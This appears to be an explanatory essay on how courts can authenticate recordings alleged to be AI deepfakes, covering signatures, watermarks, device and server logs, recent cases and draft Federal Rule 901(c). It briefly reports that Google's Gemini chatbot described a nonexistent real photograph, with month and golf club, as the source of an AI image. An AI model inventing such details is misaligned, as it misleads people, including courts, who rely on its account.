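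Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, argues that the problem is wider than the Nikon flaw, which was a design mistake in one camera. He published an AI-generated image with a valid signature identifying it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. He argues that someone who takes over an Android phone's software can make it sign files that never came from the sensor, and that nobody can realistically fix this on existing phones. A phone's owner is well placed to do this, so a signature, like the camera fingerprint, is better evidence against forgery by an outsider than by the woman herself.

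In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, a scheme outside C2PA meant to close this gap. Apple (2026) objects that other systems sign a picture only after software has processed it, so anyone who controls the software can swap the picture first. In Apple's scheme the image sensor signs the raw data before the operating system receives it. Each sensor creates its own key pair on the production line and never releases the private key, as Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Apple's servers later turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the picture. Apple says experts can inspect the software that the servers use for this.

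Apple also handles dates better. The phone collects a signed time token about every 15 minutes and keeps the most recent one. That token gives the earliest time a picture could have been taken, and a second token, requested afterwards, gives the latest. Someone who photographed a quarrel three years ago could not pass the picture off as one taken last March.

If fakes get through, Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, according to passages quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026). Apple uses a form of forensic examination to find them. Gregory reports that an AI model, whose workings Apple keeps private, scores whether the raw data look like an Apple sensor's output. He adds that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the company also checks for photographed screens. Developers raised the same objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos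 at the Sensor* (2026).

### Genuine recordings without a signature

Many genuine recordings never had a signature, and others lose theirs before they reach court. As C2PA acknowledges, social media sites routinely remove or corrupt credentials, because resizing or recompressing a file changes its data and therefore its hash.

C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the credential elsewhere and use the picture itself to find it, through an invisible watermark or a search for near matches. C2PA recommends that a person review any near matches. In the lawsuit, a recovered credential would show that a signed original resembling the disputed copy once existed. If someone had changed one word of the man's threat, the altered copy might still lead to the same credential, so somebody would have to compare the disputed copy with the original.

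A missing signature is stronger evidence that a video is fake when more genuine videos carry signatures. If 5% of genuine videos reached court with a valid signature and no fakes did, a fake would be only 1.05 times as likely as a genuine video to lack one. If 90% of genuine videos had one, a fake would be 10 times as likely to lack one. Courts are surely much closer to the first case for now, which is a reason to be cautious about a proposal to list missing metadata among the signs of fabrication under draft Rule 901(c).

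### Watermarks from generators

A signature can support a claim that a recording is genuine, whereas a generator's watermark can help identify a file as AI-generated. The generator adds a faint pattern to its output, and a detector designed for that pattern looks for it. This method depends on the developer's cooperation.

A simple watermark, cruder than commercial ones, raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by 1 according to a secret list of pluses and minuses. The detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by its entry in the list and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture of a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel, leaving a total around 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000 above or below zero. The watermark adds 1,000,000, which is 20 times as much. Chance almost never produces a total that large, so a detected watermark can be strong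 evidence that a picture came from a particular generator.

Google has put a watermark called SynthID in its generated images since 2023. On October 7, 2026, it opened a website where anyone can check an image or video. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that the site can recognise output only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok, which is not covered. The site found no watermark and displayed a message that its partners' tools were unlikely to have made the picture, but that another tool might have. The message was correct, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the picture was real.

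Suppose that 60% of AI-generated pictures and one genuine picture in 1,000 would test positive for a watermark. A positive result is then 600 times as likely for an AI-generated picture as for a genuine one, and a negative result is 2.5 times as likely for a genuine picture as for an AI-generated one. But someone forging evidence can choose a generator that adds no watermark. If only 10% of the fakes filed in court would test positive, a positive result is still 100 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine picture, but a negative result is only 1.1 times as likely for a genuine picture as for a fake.

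Watermark checks can also miss AI-generated images or wrongly flag others. Novak cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta's detector sometimes missed images made with Meta's own tools. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

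A chatbot's commentary is even less reliable. Novak generated a picture of two politicians on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot and showed it to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gemini correctly labeled it AI-generated or edited, then described the real photograph it was supposedly based on, including the month and the golf club. Novak could not find any such photograph. A watermark result offered in court should not include this kind of commentary.

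### Ro Khanna's photograph

On November 28, 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching a college football game with his father. Users of X ran it through Google's website and a similar one run by OpenAI, and both flagged it. According to Marsden's *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*, users added a note under the post: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool."

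The scene was real, but Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur framed family photographs in the room. According to *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026), when someone edits part of a picture with an AI chatbot, the watermark may cover the whole picture. The tools had correctly detected that an AI system produced the file, but the note's conclusion that the system had invented the scene was wrong.

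Khanna settled the matter by posting the original with plain white boxes over the family photographs. The tools did not flag that version. A negative result proves little, but people could now see what the AI had changed. It had distorted two of the framed photographs and removed another, which was more than he had mentioned.

Earlier that month, the reporter Olivia Reingold posted a picture, also watermarked, of an expensively dressed woman at a Democratic candidate's election party. Reingold said she had only asked ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen it, but a journalist at *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag and shoes did not match the real designer products. The watermark doesn't show whether the edit was an innocent touch-up or a large alteration. In court, the opponent should ask for the file as it was before the AI edit. The judge should also insist on testing the file the proponent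 produces, since anyone with a copy of a genuine photo can make a watermarked version by putting it through a chatbot.

### Custody, devices, logs and witnesses

Courts relied on evidence about an item's history long before anyone digitally signed a photograph, and the older kinds of evidence still work. They differ in what a forger would have to control to fake them.

Chain of custody is the record of who held an item and what each of them did with it. If police take the woman's phone, copy the video and write down its hash, anyone can later confirm that the video shown at trial is the same file. To swap the video undetected, a forger would have to tamper with both the police copy and the record of its hash. But the chain begins when the police receive the phone, so it can't rule out that the video was faked before then.

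*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas where this seems to have mattered. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to help produce an indictment. The court later dismissed the case at the government's request, and the fabrication came out when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI was involved. A perfect chain of custody from the handover onwards would not have exposed the fabrication, because the material was fabricated before the government received it.

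Besides the video, the original device, such as a phone, may keep thumbnails, a database of the photo library, app records and other files from the same hour, and a forger would have to make all of these match the fake. The woman controls her phone, so she could do some of this, but she may not know about every record, and automatic backups may preserve what she deleted. The man's expert could also look for traces of a generator on her laptop. Finding none would help her only a little, since she could have used another computer.

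Server logs are harder for her to alter. Suppose she says the threat happened at 3:14 p.m. on March 12, and a cloud company's log shows that her phone uploaded a file with the same hash as the video at 3:16. To fake that, she would have had to alter the company's records or finish the video before the event it was meant to show. An upload a week later would have left her plenty of time to fake the video. Companies often delete old logs, so her lawyer should ask for them early.

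To fake a second recording of the event, a forger must control another device or recruit its owner. A corridor camera that shows the man entering the office at 3:10 adds little, because a colleague who forged the video would have known that anyway. A recording of the same shouted sentence from a stranger's phone in the next room would be much stronger evidence. If the phone recording is 10 times as probable when the video is genuine as when it is fake, and the server log is 20 times as probable, their combined likelihood ratio is 200, provided they are independent. Independence is more likely here than between two properties of one file.

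To get past witnesses, a forger has to recruit or fool them. A colleague who was in the room could be lying or mistaken, but even a good fake can't fool someone who describes what happened before seeing the video. In this lawsuit the only witness may be the woman, who is also the suspected forger.

### Who has provenance in 2026

Signing and checking tools spread during 2026, but unevenly. Gregory lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies using C2PA's standard. According to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026), Google Messages has been able to show how supported photos, videos and audio were made since September. The feature works only on Android, doesn't show whether an item is real, and shows nothing for files without credentials. Apple's signing mode takes only still photographs, and the user has to switch it on, so it would not have helped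 with a 40-second video. Companies also use different watermarking systems. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the federal evidence committee in October that there is no universal way to verify content because each company runs its own system. Google's website partly addresses this by reading four companies' watermarks.

None of these launches shows how many recordings filed in court have a usable credential. That number would have to exclude recordings that lost their credentials in a messaging app.

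Using Apple's mode also costs money, because it works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro models, which start at $1,199, according to an announcement that Tsai (2026) quotes in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports launch restrictions in China and the European Union. Brinsa objects more generally that courts relying on a file's history will favour whoever has records of it. A tenant with an old phone may have only a copy of a copy, while a company with managed phones and archived logs can document its photographs.

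Courts could credit a signature when a file has one and draw no conclusion when it doesn't. This is reasonable while signatures are rare, because most authentic files lack one and its absence reveals little. The policy will become harder to defend as signatures spread, because a missing signature will then be meaningful evidence against a file. The people without signatures will by then mostly be those who couldn't afford a newer device.

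Gregory's experience at WITNESS suggests another reply. The human rights organisation began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as false. Provenance was meant to protect those filming, who had little power, from such denials. Apple's scheme also avoids revealing who took a picture, which matters to someone documenting abuses by a government. In the lawsuit, a signature would also make it harder for experts hired by a wealthy partner to cast doubt on a genuine video.

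The older evidence costs less, since a colleague can testify without owning a new phone and many cheap phones back up their files. A party can also demand an opponent's records, though lawyers charge for that work. Access is still unequal, but it would also be unequal if courts relied on forensic examination instead, because the tenant would have to pay an expert.

Judges can reduce the richer party's advantage by also asking what a forger would have to control to fake that party's evidence. If the man's company runs its own security cameras and log server, its records support his account less strongly than a phone company's would. Optional signing raises a similar problem, because a landlord could sign the photographs that show damage and leave the ones taken after the repair unsigned. The tenant should therefore ask for both sets.

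## How courts handle recordings alleged to be fake

Judges ruling on alleged deepfakes have often relied on witnesses who recognised the scene, flaws that anyone could notice, and accounts of how the file turned up, with little help from forensic tests or digital signatures.

### Recognising the scene

A woman in Iowa received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and her body, and she identified the abuser by a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Police never recovered the device that made the recording and could not establish the file's history. At trial, the defendant, Amyda, argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made.

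The Iowa Supreme Court rejected a challenge to video evidence in *State v. Amyda* on October 9, 2026, according to Brown's *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (2026). The court held that a recording's distinctive characteristics and the circumstances around it can authenticate it, and that the victim's detailed testimony was enough in this case. Amyda also objected that the video was a copy of doubtful authenticity. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity.

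The victim's testimony was better evidence than recognising a face usually is, because a forger would have needed to know what her bedroom, her body and Amyda's tattoo looked like, whereas anyone can copy a face from social media. But the court applied the usual low standard, so it did not have to find that the video was authentic.

New York's highest court has been more sceptical. *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, a summary by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck and King, describes a ruling on video clips that surfaced in bizarre circumstances long after they were made. The majority held that the party offering the clips had not dispelled the resulting doubts. In the majority's view, accurately showing a particular place is no longer enough to authenticate a clip, because deepfakes have made it riskier to rely on a match between a video's details and a witness's memory. Daley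 (2026) reports in *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* that defence lawyers called the decision a "clarion call" for verification.

The two rulings are partly compatible, because a place is easier to copy than a victim's body and an abuser's tattoo, and the New York clips' strange history counted against them. But the courts put the burden on different parties. Amyda lost in Iowa because he had no evidence of fakery, while the proponent in New York lost for failing to remove doubts. If the Iowa court had followed the New York approach, the missing device and unknown history might have kept the video out.

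Daniel Capra, the reporter for the federal evidence committee, raised the same problem at its May 2026 meeting. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, he cited a New York appellate ruling, apparently this one, in which the dissent objected that proponents would now have to prove in every case that their evidence was not a deepfake. He also cited a contrary ruling from the federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia, which held that a witness's testimony authenticated a video despite the opponent's credible deepfake challenge.

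### Flaws a judge could see

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California civil case, plaintiffs without a lawyer asked for summary judgment and submitted videos of supposed witnesses. Two, exhibits 6A and 6C, appeared to show a woman named Geri Haas testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded in September 2025 that both were deepfakes.

She noticed that the speaker showed no facial expressions and that the video looped, according to passages of her order reproduced by EDRM, a legal technology organisation. She contrasted the two videos with exhibit 36, which appeared to show Haas in a real interaction. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes other signs from the order: the speakers spoke in a monotone, used odd words and did not pause where expected, and their mouth movements did not match the words.

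Kolakowski compared the disputed videos with an exemplar, as an expert would, but she did so informally and without an expert's help. She found differences, although the exemplar also came from the plaintiffs, and she described it only as appearing genuine. Looping is better evidence of a fake than a monotone voice, because a nervous witness reading from a script might sound monotone, but a genuine recording of someone talking should almost never loop. A newer generator would probably have avoided both flaws.

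Kolakowski also found evidence in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. Maridol Mendones, one of the plaintiffs, tried to blame Haas for the video. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the metadata for exhibit 6A listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Kolakowski pointed out that Apple's built-in AI features did not arrive until iOS 18 and required an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max.

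Anyone can edit metadata, and Kolakowski made her point only "assuming the veracity" of it. But the mismatch weakened Mendones's case whether or not the metadata was accurate. If it was, that phone's software could not have been responsible, and if it wasn't, someone had put false information in a file the plaintiffs were offering as genuine.

The plaintiffs also had trouble producing the people in their evidence. At a hearing in June 2025, Mendones said some of the witnesses were dead or that she could not reach them. In July, Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the material and submit declarations. She then imposed terminating sanctions, which ended their case.

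A later court opinion, published by FindLaw, describes *Mendones* as apparently one of the first times a trial court faced deepfake video evidence. The case is only moderately encouraging as a precedent for catching fakes, because the videos were bad enough to arouse suspicion before anyone investigated their source.

### A fabrication that reached an indictment

In the federal case in Texas, an informant fabricated a recording that helped to get somebody indicted, but no court seems to have tested it. Brinsa notes that the docket contains no reason for the later dismissal and no ruling on authenticity. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examiner caught the fake.

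The federal evidence committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, so the case is weak evidence about generators.

### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The federal committee's answer to such cases is a draft that it has been working on for several years. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes it as "prepared, but not approved". If the draft were in force in the lawsuit over the phone video, the dispute would go roughly like this:

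1. The woman offers the video and testifies that it shows what happened. This meets the ordinary standard under Rule 901(a), and unless the man challenges the video, she need do nothing more.
2. The man gives reasonable notice, normally before trial, that he will present evidence of fabrication.
3. He presents evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone fabricated the video, in whole or in part, with generative AI. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
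4. If he succeeds, the woman has to persuade the judge that the video is more likely than not authentic. If the judge thinks the chances are exactly even, she loses.
5. If the judge admits the video, the man can still try to persuade the jury that it is fake.

Furman, who chairs the committee, called the higher standard in the fourth step the draft's main innovation. He compared the last step to how courts handle a confession that the defendant says the police coerced. Even if the judge admits the confession, the defendant can still argue coercion to the jury.

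Much depends on the minimum needed to satisfy the third step. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how an opponent could ever show fabrication if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but suggested looking at which device an item came from, or whether it appears among genuine items. In the lawsuit, the man might show that the video is missing from the phone's library, or that his partner had recently cloned his voice.

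He might also offer a detector result that flags the recording as fake. In the earlier example, where 2% of contested recordings were fake, a flag from a fairly good detector raised the chance of fakery only to 28%, so a judge could reasonably want more evidence. The draft does not specify whether the man's evidence at this stage has to be admissible at trial. Because Rule 104(a) frees judges from most evidence rules when they decide preliminary questions, he might be able to use a detector printout that the jury could not see.

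Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant could make the required showing fairly easily, for example by swearing that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would first have to find such a statement sufficient. If judges usually found sworn denials sufficient, defendants like Amyda could often force the prosecution to meet the higher standard. But someone framed by a good fake may have only his own word, so he might be unable to reach the fourth step if judges never found it sufficient.

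The draft also covers only fabrication by generative AI. Capra explained that other fakes are much easier to detect. This limit means an opponent needs some idea of how the fake was made, and the Texas recording might not qualify because nobody knows how it was made. The rule would apply to documents as well as recordings, so if the woman had forged the partner's signature on a note admitting a debt, the standard would depend on whether she used generative AI or signed it by hand. Furman suggested covering all fakes, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant because that would change settled law on other evidence, including social media posts.

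### What a match would be worth

A proponent can ordinarily authenticate a recording by any of the methods in Rule 901(b), such as testimony from a witness with knowledge or comparison by an expert. The committee explains in the draft's note that this would no longer be enough once the opponent had shown evidence of AI fabrication. Those methods establish that a jury could find the item authentic, but the judge would then have to find that it is probably authentic.

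According to the note, a witness with knowledge may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine, so such testimony "will not ordinarily prove more likely than not" that a recording is genuine. This is convincing for a witness who recognises the man's face and voice, but less so for the woman who says she was in the room. A fake could not have fooled her about what she saw that day, though she could be lying. The judge can leave her credibility to the jury under the current standard, but would have to decide whether to believe her under the draft.

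Expert comparison would no longer get a video admitted automatically either. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the video is authentic. The expert then reports that it has property F, such as the usual pattern of camera noise. If F has a likelihood ratio of 95, the chance rises to about 98%, and the judge admits the video. If the alleged generator was trained to reproduce F and the ratio is 1.06, the chance rises only to 41%, and the judge excludes it. Today, an expert's testimony to the same match could meet the low standard for admission in either case, provided the judge found the method reliable enough to admit the testimony.

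The new standard would not always be hard to meet. From a starting probability of 40%, any finding with a likelihood ratio above 1.5 would raise the probability above 50%, and a ratio between 1 and 2 is too low to count as even weak support on ENFSI's scale. From 10%, the expert would need a ratio above 9. Judges do not have to assign such probabilities, and few would.

The draft's third step would help examiners. At present, an opponent doesn't have to say how the alleged fake was made, but to meet this step, the man would usually have to say something about how his partner made it. If he named a generator, the expert could test how often its videos have F.

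### Whether to wait

In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now, mainly because courts had seen so few alleged deepfakes. The Federal Judicial Center had surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 of them (1.6%) reported a deepfake challenge. Of the rest, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering a claim of fabrication, as the draft does, and a narrow majority favoured amending the rules.

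The survey is good evidence that federal judges seldom have to rule on alleged deepfakes, but it could not count deepfakes that nobody challenged. A commentary published by Xira objects that the committee's reasoning assumes people had found and recorded every deepfake. A search for rulings on authenticity could easily have missed the Texas fabrication, for instance.

Some committee members thought deepfakes posed no new problem. One said that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that judges have handled them under the existing rules. Members also noted that knowingly offering a deepfake as evidence is a crime, which should deter people, though less so if they expect to get away with it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools they needed, and she still thinks so, according to Starling Lab (2026).

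Furman accepted that courts have coped with forgery but thought AI fakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect, and especially persuasive when a jury can see or hear them. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, had made a similar argument two years earlier in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. He said that fake evidence was not new, but that more people than ever could now make it convincingly.

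That seems right, and the same difference makes generators a greater threat than skilled handwriting forgers. But it does not show that the draft is the right remedy. Shapiro warned that a new rule could encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because defendants are unwilling to reveal their strategy. A defendant could then raise the issue mid-trial.

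The draft would still take a long time to come into effect, although the committee hopes to limit the harm of waiting by keeping it ready for use "without delay". Furman told the May meeting that even if the committee had published the draft that summer, it could not have taken effect before December 1, 2028, and he accepted that holding another conference first would add another year. If the woman's case goes to trial in 2029, the judge will almost certainly apply the current rule.

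Until then, a witness can be enough to answer even a credible challenge, as in the Virginia case. A state could act sooner. Furman expects deepfakes to appear more often in state courts, so family courts may have more reason to do so.

### The October conference

The committee planned two panels for its autumn meeting, one of AI experts and one of civil and criminal trial lawyers. On October 15, 2026, OpenAI told the judiciary that even further technical progress might not produce a scientific way to identify AI fakes, according to Epoch Times' *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026). Meta also warned that deepfakes could cause the courts difficulties, IBTimes UK reports.

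OpenAI knows more than most about what its own generators can do, but it also benefits if courts don't expect its tools to detect every fake. Its warning is consistent with the mathematical result that no test can work if fakes become statistically identical to genuine recordings. That result doesn't show that today's fakes are that good, and some tests still detect nearly all the output of a known generator.

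If OpenAI is right, opponents at the draft's first step would rarely be able to show fabrication from the file alone and would need evidence about devices, motives or missing originals. At the second step, proponents could not rely on a clean forensic result to answer that showing. The judge would then be comparing two accounts of where the file came from.

The committee has not adopted the draft. Law360 reports that the wider AI project faces concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI, and that officials may shelve it.

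### Who should decide

Rival proposals differ from the draft mainly in how they divide decisions between the judge and the jury. Grimm and Maura Grossman, who is now building the detection tool for Canadian courts, proposed their own Rule 901(c) to the committee in 2024. Under their rule, if the opponent made a sufficient showing that an item was fabricated, the proponent would have had to show that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect.

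Unlike the committee's draft, that test lets the judge consider what is at stake. Under the draft, a judge who thinks a video is 55% likely to be authentic finds it authentic, whether it shows a murder or a dented car. Grimm and Grossman's test would let the judge exclude the murder video if a mistake would do too much harm. But a video's value as proof depends largely on whether it is genuine, so the judge would still have to estimate how likely that is, with no fixed standard for how sure to be.

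Dalal and colleagues propose something similar without a new rule. They recommend a hearing on disputed evidence well before trial. Before letting the jury decide the dispute, the judge would consider under the existing Rule 403 whether the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the item's value as proof. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, the judge would lean towards admitting the item in a close case, whereas under Grimm and Grossman's test the judge would lean towards excluding it. An early hearing would also help either side obtain a cloud company's logs before the company deletes them.

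Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, would go furthest in limiting the jury's role. She proposes that the judge alone decide whether a recording is authentic and instruct the jury to accept that decision. This would stop a lawyer from casting doubt on a genuine video after the judge had ruled on it. But if the judge admitted a fake recording of a man making a threat, he could no longer try to persuade the jury that he never made it. In a criminal case, a defendant would surely object that this undermined the right to trial by jury.

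Both Delfino's proposal and the committee's draft assume that judges are better placed than jurors to identify fakes. The study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier gives reason to doubt that, because participants with legal training did no better than anyone else at telling real media from AI-generated media. Capra argued that judges would improve because they see many cases. But people in the face-recognition experiment improved when they were told after each answer whether they had been right, whereas a judge who admits a fake will usually never find out.

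Judges have one advantage, access to evidence beyond the recording. A judge can order a party to hand over a phone, question the people who handled the file, and postpone a decision until an expert has tested it. Kolakowski's order to the plaintiffs in *Mendones* is an example. These powers are a reason to have judges investigate where a file came from, but not a reason to trust a judge over a juror to recognize a fake by looking at it.

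### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people caught in genuine recordings, because the claim that a recording is AI-generated is more believable now than it would have been ten years ago. This advantage is called the liar's dividend.

A claim that a recording is fake becomes weaker evidence as more people make it falsely. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone framed by a fake recording calls it fake. If only 10% of people caught in genuine recordings do the same, the claim is 10 times as likely when the recording is fake as when it is genuine. If 90% of them do, it is only about 1.1 times as likely. When false denials are routine, a truthful denial from someone who has been framed therefore carries little weight.

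That assumes jurors adjust their views sensibly. They may instead become suspicious of all recordings, as participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study seemed to do when they dismissed genuine videos. Liars would then benefit from claiming a recording was fake, even if the claim gave jurors almost no information.

American judges already have some ways to limit unfounded claims that evidence is fake. In its note to the draft, the committee cites *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 appeal in which the court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to any message in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

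These rulings apply to lawyers who cast doubt on recordings in general. They would not, and should not, stop the man from testifying that this video is fake. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) proposes new jury instructions to prevent parties from benefiting from false deepfake claims. A judge could remind jurors that the existence of deepfakes is not evidence that a particular recording is one. The judge would have to avoid suggesting that the recording is genuine, because jurors could take that as the judge's opinion.

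Canadian judges have similar advice but no proposed change in the burden of proof. The Canadian Judicial Council has published guidance on digital evidence that may involve AI. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. The guidance warns that parties may present fakes as genuine or dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Under it, judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it merely because the technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration.

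The guidance refers to *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the defence claimed that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. The court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claims because nothing supported them. The Iowa court treated Amyda's argument similarly a year later, so the two countries' courts handle these claims more alike than their rulemaking suggests.

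The Canadian approach is flexible, but it gives judges no particular standard to apply once a party produces evidence that a recording is fake. Judges may need one soon because, according to Mach (2026) in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes and more false claims that real evidence is fake.

Under either country's approach, evidence about the particular recording most helps a party who honestly disputes it. If the man never made the threat, a building log showing that he left the office before 3:14 p.m. would help him more than expert testimony on how convincing deepfakes have become.
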